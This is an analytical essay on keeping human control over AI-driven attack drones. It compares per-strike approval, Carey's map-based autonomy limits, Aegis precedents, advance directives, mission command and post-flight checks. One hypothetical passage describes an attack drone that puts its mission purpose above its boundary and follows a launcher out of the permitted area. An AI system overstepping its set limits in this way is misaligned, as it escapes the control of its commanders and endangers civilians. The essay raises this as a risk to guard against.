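### Rules and practice in other countries

The current version of Joint Service Publication 936, Britain's main rulebook for military AI, dates from November 2024, according to The Cove. British ministers have said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for lacking a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, it is difficult to check whether ministers are keeping their word. RUSI's commentary on Britain's plans for lethal drone swarms suggests that this will soon matter.

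NATO adopted its principles for responsible AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. Their effect depends on national armies, because NATO's members own most of the alliance's drones and write their own rules of engagement. But NATO also runs some command software itself, including a version of Maven it bought for its military headquarters in 2025, so its standard of "judgment and care" applies to its own staff too.

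Israel isn't known to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its army cited internal directives in its reply to the Lavender investigation, but they aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them with the 20-second check that one officer described.

China published a position paper in 2021 that called for weapons to stay under human control. It has not fought a war with networked drones, so there is no combat practice to compare with the paper. Its written commitments restrict it little, because it later defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly.

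Russia, by contrast, has few written limits, but there is plenty of evidence from combat. It has never said publicly how much human control a drone needs, so even the V2Us that could not receive orders don't break any published Russian rule on human control.

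## Which arrangements could keep control when people cannot approve every strike?

Published rules, where they exist, are little help to a commander who has more targets than the staff can check, or whose drones lose their links before a target appears. In either case, the brigade at the river crossing could attack only what a person has approved, and accept that it will attack less. Or people could make the main judgments earlier, by deciding what a drone may attack, where and for how long, and let the drone pick the individual target.

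### The case for approving each strike

Rules written in advance can't cover everything that ought to stop an attack. An officer looking at the orchard may notice people queuing beside the "launcher", or remember the same vehicle repairing power lines yesterday. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that operators must be able to use what they know about the situation to reject any recommendation, even one with high statistical confidence.

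The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that newer software makes human approval more important. Recognition programs can fail without warning in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and an enemy can deliberately cause such failures. Researchers have made a program read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on it, though a person would still see a stop sign. Drones with the same software also tend to make the same errors. A person who approves each strike may notice the problem after the first mistake, but under a standing permission the strikes continue until somebody cancels it or no drones are left.

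Approval can also take less time than its critics suggest. The same group quotes Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, who says people wouldn't have to steer a weapon, "only remain in charge of authorizing targets". In the original orchard strike, the commander approved the launcher as a target before the jamming began, and the drone finished the attack alone. Approving each strike therefore requires contact with the drone only until the strike is approved. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of Britain's defence research laboratory, want systems with modes that require human input at specific steps in targeting, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

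Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum for a necessary mission if they notified Congress, and the law would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay. The proposal's main attraction is that anyone who wanted to leave the person out would have to justify it.

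The five-second minimum is harder to defend. The group relies partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them. The group concludes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and gain little after about seven. But it also writes that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which is difficult to reconcile with a minimum of five. Recognising a crane lorry in a grainy image may also take longer than taking in traffic, yet the commander who approved the launcher after eight seconds would meet the minimum.

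*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) questions whether a human authoriser is a sufficient safeguard, citing the use of decision support systems in Gaza and Ukraine. The evidence on hurried approval supports that doubt, but it is at least as much a reason to slow approvals down as to abandon them.

When a target appears after the link has failed, nobody can approve a strike on it. Defenders of per-strike approval have to accept that the drone should then leave the target alone, even though a launcher may survive to shell the crossing again. That risk is reasonable near houses but much harder to justify on empty ground.

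### Carey's program and map

Michael Carey's August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute proposes attaching responsibility to two decisions that commanders can make without hurrying. The first is which program a drone runs, meaning the instructions it has before the moment of attack: which classes of target it may engage, under what rules, and how much it may do alone. The second is how much autonomy to allow in each part of the battlefield. Commanders would divide a map of the battlefield into cells, classify each by risk, and set a temporary limit on autonomy in each. A drone could act alone in a cell only if it had a high enough certified rating for the program it was running.

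One flight may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory, so choosing a program would not be enough. A program strict enough for the village would lose most of the benefits of autonomy elsewhere, and staff could not switch programs by radio if jamming cut the link. A boundary and an expiry time that staff load before launch still work without a link. Armies already use similar controls, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", areas that commanders open to attack for set periods.

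In a hypothetical example, a brigade launches an attack drone at 2 p.m. with permission that expires at 2:20. It is rated to attack rocket launchers on its own, but only on open ground.

| Distance from launch | Ground | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 km | Open ground | Find and attack launchers by itself |
| 8 to 10 km | Village | Attack a launcher that a person approves by radio |
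| 10 to 10.4 km | Strip of open ground | Find and attack launchers by itself |
| 10.4 to 12 km | Area around a hospital | Attack only if a person approves and can call it off until impact |
| Beyond 12 km | Open ground | Find and attack launchers by itself |

At 60 kilometres an hour, the drone reaches the village at 2.08 and leaves the hospital area at 2.12. It changes its own permissions at each boundary. If jamming cuts the link over the village, nobody can approve a target, so the drone flies on without attacking. Carey would let a drone rated higher than this one act alone even near the hospital.

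If a headwind slows the drone to 36 kilometres an hour, it leaves the hospital area at 2.20, just as its permission ends. Carey would have it switch to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new permission. If the brigade has defined that mode as flying home without attacking, the drone must turn back even with a launcher in view. The brigade also needs a rule for a drone that is already diving when its permission ends. If the final approach takes 30 seconds, the simplest rule is to start no attack after 2.19 and 30 seconds.

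When the drone's position is uncertain, the area where it may act shrinks. With satellite navigation jammed and the 2 percent drift from the earlier example, its position estimate could be 200 metres off after ten kilometres. The strip between the village and the hospital area is 400 metres wide, so even when the estimate puts the drone in the middle, it could be at either edge. Carey would not certify it to act alone there, so the brigade should treat the strip as part of the hospital area.

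Carey describes a drone changing programs when it crosses a line, but its target may be on the other side. In the example, the drone at 7.9 kilometres is over open ground and may be able to see a launcher parked against a house in the village. The ceiling should depend on the target's location rather than the drone's, with a margin for the warhead's fragments.

### Is Aegis a good precedent?

Carey's main example of program selection is Aegis, a US Navy combat system that can track and shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. Aegis commanders already choose in advance among "doctrines", sets of rules that allow different degrees of autonomy against different expected threats. The system acts within the chosen rules, so the commander doesn't have to approve every interception.

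A warship is an easier case than a drone over an orchard, as Carey acknowledges. It moves slowly, acts largely in defence and has many people aboard for each machine. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that Aegis and Patriot use fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given result, which they often can't do with a trained recognition program. A crew using Aegis can still misidentify a target. The American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 carried the system, and its crew decided to fire, so human approval didn't prevent the mistake.

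Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is a closer parallel. It destroys incoming drones in flight without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline*, which argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. The argument is strong for this task because the attacker determines how fast defenders must act and the targets carry no people.

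Weapons that search for targets on the surface have a less encouraging history. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes a version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy developed in the 1980s. A crew could fire it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, and it would search for the ship by radar. The United States never used it against an enemy. A later project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, was a small flying weapon that searched for vehicles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. Deveraux argues that AI and cheap drones have made such weapons worthwhile. They have made the weapons cheaper, but realistic tests are needed to show how much they have reduced the risk of unintended attacks.

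Whoever selects a mode also has to know what it will do. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Ten days later, a tactical director ordered launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare, and taking them off standby automatically started the engagement that killed an American pilot. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses this case to argue against loose supervision. It is at least as much a warning about mode selection, since the director chose the mode and either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do.

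### Where the map could fail

In an article for the Modern War Institute, legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that finds an enemy vehicle in a remote area and predicts that it will reach houses in fifteen seconds. The drone requests approval, gets no answer, and fires with one second left, killing six civilians. A planner had authorised strikes in remote areas, so the attack was within the limits. Like Ekelhof, Trabucco looks for control well before the final approval. Her scenario also shows how a boundary can create a deadline, because the chance to attack ends when the vehicle crosses it. A system that uses boundaries should therefore hold fire when a request for approval goes unanswered.

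If doctors move a clinic into a school after a drone takes off, a drone without a communications link will keep using the old map. Permissions that expire quickly limit how outdated the map can be, but only if somebody checks the ground again before renewing them. An officer who renews twenty cells with one click extends the permissions without checking whether the map is still accurate.

A drone's certification becomes less reliable the more its tests differ from the battlefield. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that software trained on overhead pictures of Houston would perform badly in Russia or Germany. Early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, Maven's image software, which had been trained mainly on American operations in Afghanistan, was of little use for following refugees until developers added satellite pictures of Ukraine. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants every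 system to come with a record of its training gaps, its known failures and the uses for which it isn't certified. A drone's rating would also be of little help in judging a target chosen by other software, which is why CSIS wants to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon.

Carey's case depends on commanders having time to judge areas properly. Suppose a brigade's sector is ten kilometres square and staff divide it into 400 cells, each 500 metres across. If each permission lasts an hour, someone has to approve a cell every nine seconds, about as fast as the hurried commander approved the launcher. With cells a kilometre across and permissions lasting six hours, someone has to approve one every 3.6 minutes, but the map is coarser and older. Making the map more accurate can therefore recreate the queue of approvals it was meant to remove.

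The brigade could avoid this by keeping every cell closed to autonomous attack unless a commander opens it. At ten openings an hour, the commander would have six minutes for each. As another remedy, Carey would welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as people make the final decision, because he expects software to become better than people at classifying cells. But an officer might accept a drafted map without checking it, as can happen with machine-made targets, and one careless approval could cover ten strikes.

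In the reported Ukrainian trial of drones in "Terminator mode", the designated area was almost the only limit. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to that area before switching to the mode. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, objects that in such a mission the human decides only that "anything the machine identifies inside this box may be attacked". Carey's ratings, target classes and time limits would narrow that permission considerably, but the objection still applies to every object the software places in a permitted class. It matters much more in a village than in an empty field where only launchers are on the target list.

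Nobody has publicly tested the full proposal. Armies have long experience with kill boxes and preset programs, but not with drones that change their own authority to attack as they move from one area to another.

### Orders for situations that haven't happened

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive for weapons that will operate out of contact or faster than people can follow. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients can state which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide.

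A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and simulation specialists. In simulations, they would slow down fast engagements and speed up long, uneventful missions so that people could consider the decisions at a human pace. The directive would set out the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, and what the system must record. The commander would sign it, and more senior commanders would have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility. Planners could revise it before launch or for the next operation, but the weapon could not depart from it while out of contact.

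This method covers more than Carey's map. In the orchard example, a directive could specify what to do if a second vehicle parks beside the launcher, smoke hides the farmhouse or fuel runs low. But preparing it would take much longer, and a mobile launcher won't stay in place for a week of simulations. The method seems better suited to missions that a force can plan well ahead or repeats often.

Devitt also takes seriously a warning from medicine, where research has often failed to find that advance care directives improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that patients and doctors didn't anticipate. War is no more predictable, and Devitt recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. A machine can at least stick to a small set of actions, which makes it easier to plan for. The military directive is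 still an untested concept, and Australia, the country in Devitt's case study, has not adopted it.

### Delegating to a machine as if to a subordinate

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and limits and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A machine would receive the same kind of order. The commander would decide what to do, why, and how much risk to accept, and the machine would decide how to do it.

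In their fictional example, a ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to favour concealment over speed, and asks for a message with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message about this does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The detour is already under way when the news reaches the commander, who approves it.

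Most people would want the vehicle to do that, since the soldier might otherwise die beside a fallen tree. An attack drone that reasoned the same way would be dangerous. If it were ordered to protect the crossing by destroying launchers inside the orchard, and a launcher drove fifty metres outside, the drone might put the purpose above the boundary and follow the launcher towards the farmhouse. The vehicle has more freedom after it loses contact, whereas Carey's drone becomes more restricted when its permission runs out.

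Hepworth and colleagues require certified limits, and a commander could let a drone choose its own route while keeping every limit on force absolute. Their model would then add flexibility where mistakes are least likely to kill a civilian. This arrangement has the least evidence of any here, because its only demonstration is a story about an unarmed vehicle. Published Australian doctrine is also incomplete, as The Cove points out, because it doesn't yet specify what standard applies to a commander who authorises a strike on an AI's recommendation.

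### Checking before take-off and after landing

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) assumes that nobody can contact the drone in flight or inspect its software, so people control its inputs and check its outputs. Before the mission, those involved, ideally including lawyers and operators, turn broad values such as "act lawfully" into verifiable rules such as "don't cross this restricted zone". After landing, staff compare the flight with the rules and report any violation. A violation leads to a review, which may change the rules for the next mission.

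The example is an unarmed surveillance drone. The planner needs a map and suitable weather, and must know the operating area, any restricted zones and the location of electronic threats. If anything is missing, the process loops back until the planner has it. Someone then approves the flight. Afterwards, an evaluator checks whether the drone stayed inside the area, avoided the prohibited zones and followed its route.

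Verdiesen and colleagues simulated these steps on a computer, drawing on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They used the simulation, which they call a "toy example", to test whether the procedure could work, not whether a drone followed it. A new setting requires new rules, but nobody can change the rules or stop a violation during the flight.

The brigade would face two problems if it used this framework for attack drones. An evaluator can easily check a flight path against a map, but checking compliance with "attack only launchers" requires knowing what the target really was. A one-way attack drone also destroys its own log unless it transmits the data first. The framework can help evaluators check after a mission whether drones stayed within Carey's boundaries, but it can't replace those boundaries.

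### Practical limits

Limits on target type are the simplest to state. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could bar autonomous weapons from attacking people, or from attacking wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. The second rule would protect drivers of crane lorries, but many rocket launchers are wheeled trucks, so the brigade might be unable to use the weapons against its main target. Deveraux worries that the weapons would be much less useful if they could attack only easily distinguished targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles. The Pentagon would therefore set few sweeping limits, and commanders would have to set others for each mission, including flight paths, attack areas and how long a drone may operate without human contact.

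Commanders should set the area and duration of a permission together. Suppose civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of the far bank at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one enters a particular square kilometre during a 15-minute permission is about 5 percent. Doubling either the area or the time raises it to nearly 10 percent. A commander who wants to search a larger area can keep the risk the same by shortening the permission.

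Drones that can't communicate can't keep a shared count of their strikes, so the surest way to limit strikes is to launch fewer drones. Ten drones that all mistake farm trailers for launchers could destroy ten trailers, but if the brigade sends two and waits for the scout's pictures before sending more, it would destroy at most two. The delay may let real launchers escape, so a unit might send larger groups once it has checked the software's results in that area.

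Abort functions can help even when the link is poor. A short abort message needs far less bandwidth than live video, so it may get through after the video cuts out, though jamming can block it too. Designers can also program a drone to abort on its own if the target no longer resembles the approved image.

Under staged authority, riskier missions need approval from a higher level. Deveraux would have a division or joint task force control the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions release others. At the river, the brigade commander might approve missions on the empty bank and leave those in the village to division. Division probably has more lawyers and more time but knows less about the village. Deveraux also warns that keeping authority too high would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that commanders rarely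 use.

Reviews after missions can show whether all these settings worked in practice. Deveraux proposes that units report every use of an autonomous weapon and that investigators have technical knowledge. He also suggests a possible shared database of mishaps, like the one for aviation safety. Reviewers should also examine missions that appear successful, since the drone may have hit the wrong object. If they find such mistakes, the drone should lose its rating for that kind of ground until somebody has fixed the cause.

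A force can combine these arrangements, and Carey's map already includes human approval in some cells. Only per-strike approval and preset programs have a long record in combat, so the assessments in the other rows below are based on design rather than combat results.

| Arrangement | Dependence on a live link | Human workload | Response to changed circumstances | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
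| Approval of each strike | Until approval, or until impact if someone must be able to abort | High, and rises with every target | Good until approval, then only while the link lasts | Names who approved each target, but may conceal a hurried decision |
| Program selection alone | None after launch, except to switch programs | Low during the mission | Poor without a link | Names who chose the rules, but not a person who chose the target |
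| Program with map limits | Only in cells that require human approval | Moderate, and rises with smaller cells or shorter permissions | Adjusts to place and time, but misses new arrivals | Names who opened each cell, for how long and on what rating |
| Advance control directive | None during the mission | Very high beforehand, low afterwards | Covers only what planners foresaw | Strong on who signed and what they considered |
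| Meaningful human command | Used for consultation, but the machine can continue without it | Low during the mission, after extensive training | Flexible, but the machine may loosen a limit | Names the commander, but leaves room to dispute whether an action fitted the order |
| Checks before and after flight | None | Moderate for each flight | None until the next flight | Strong for the route if the data survive, weak for the choice of target |
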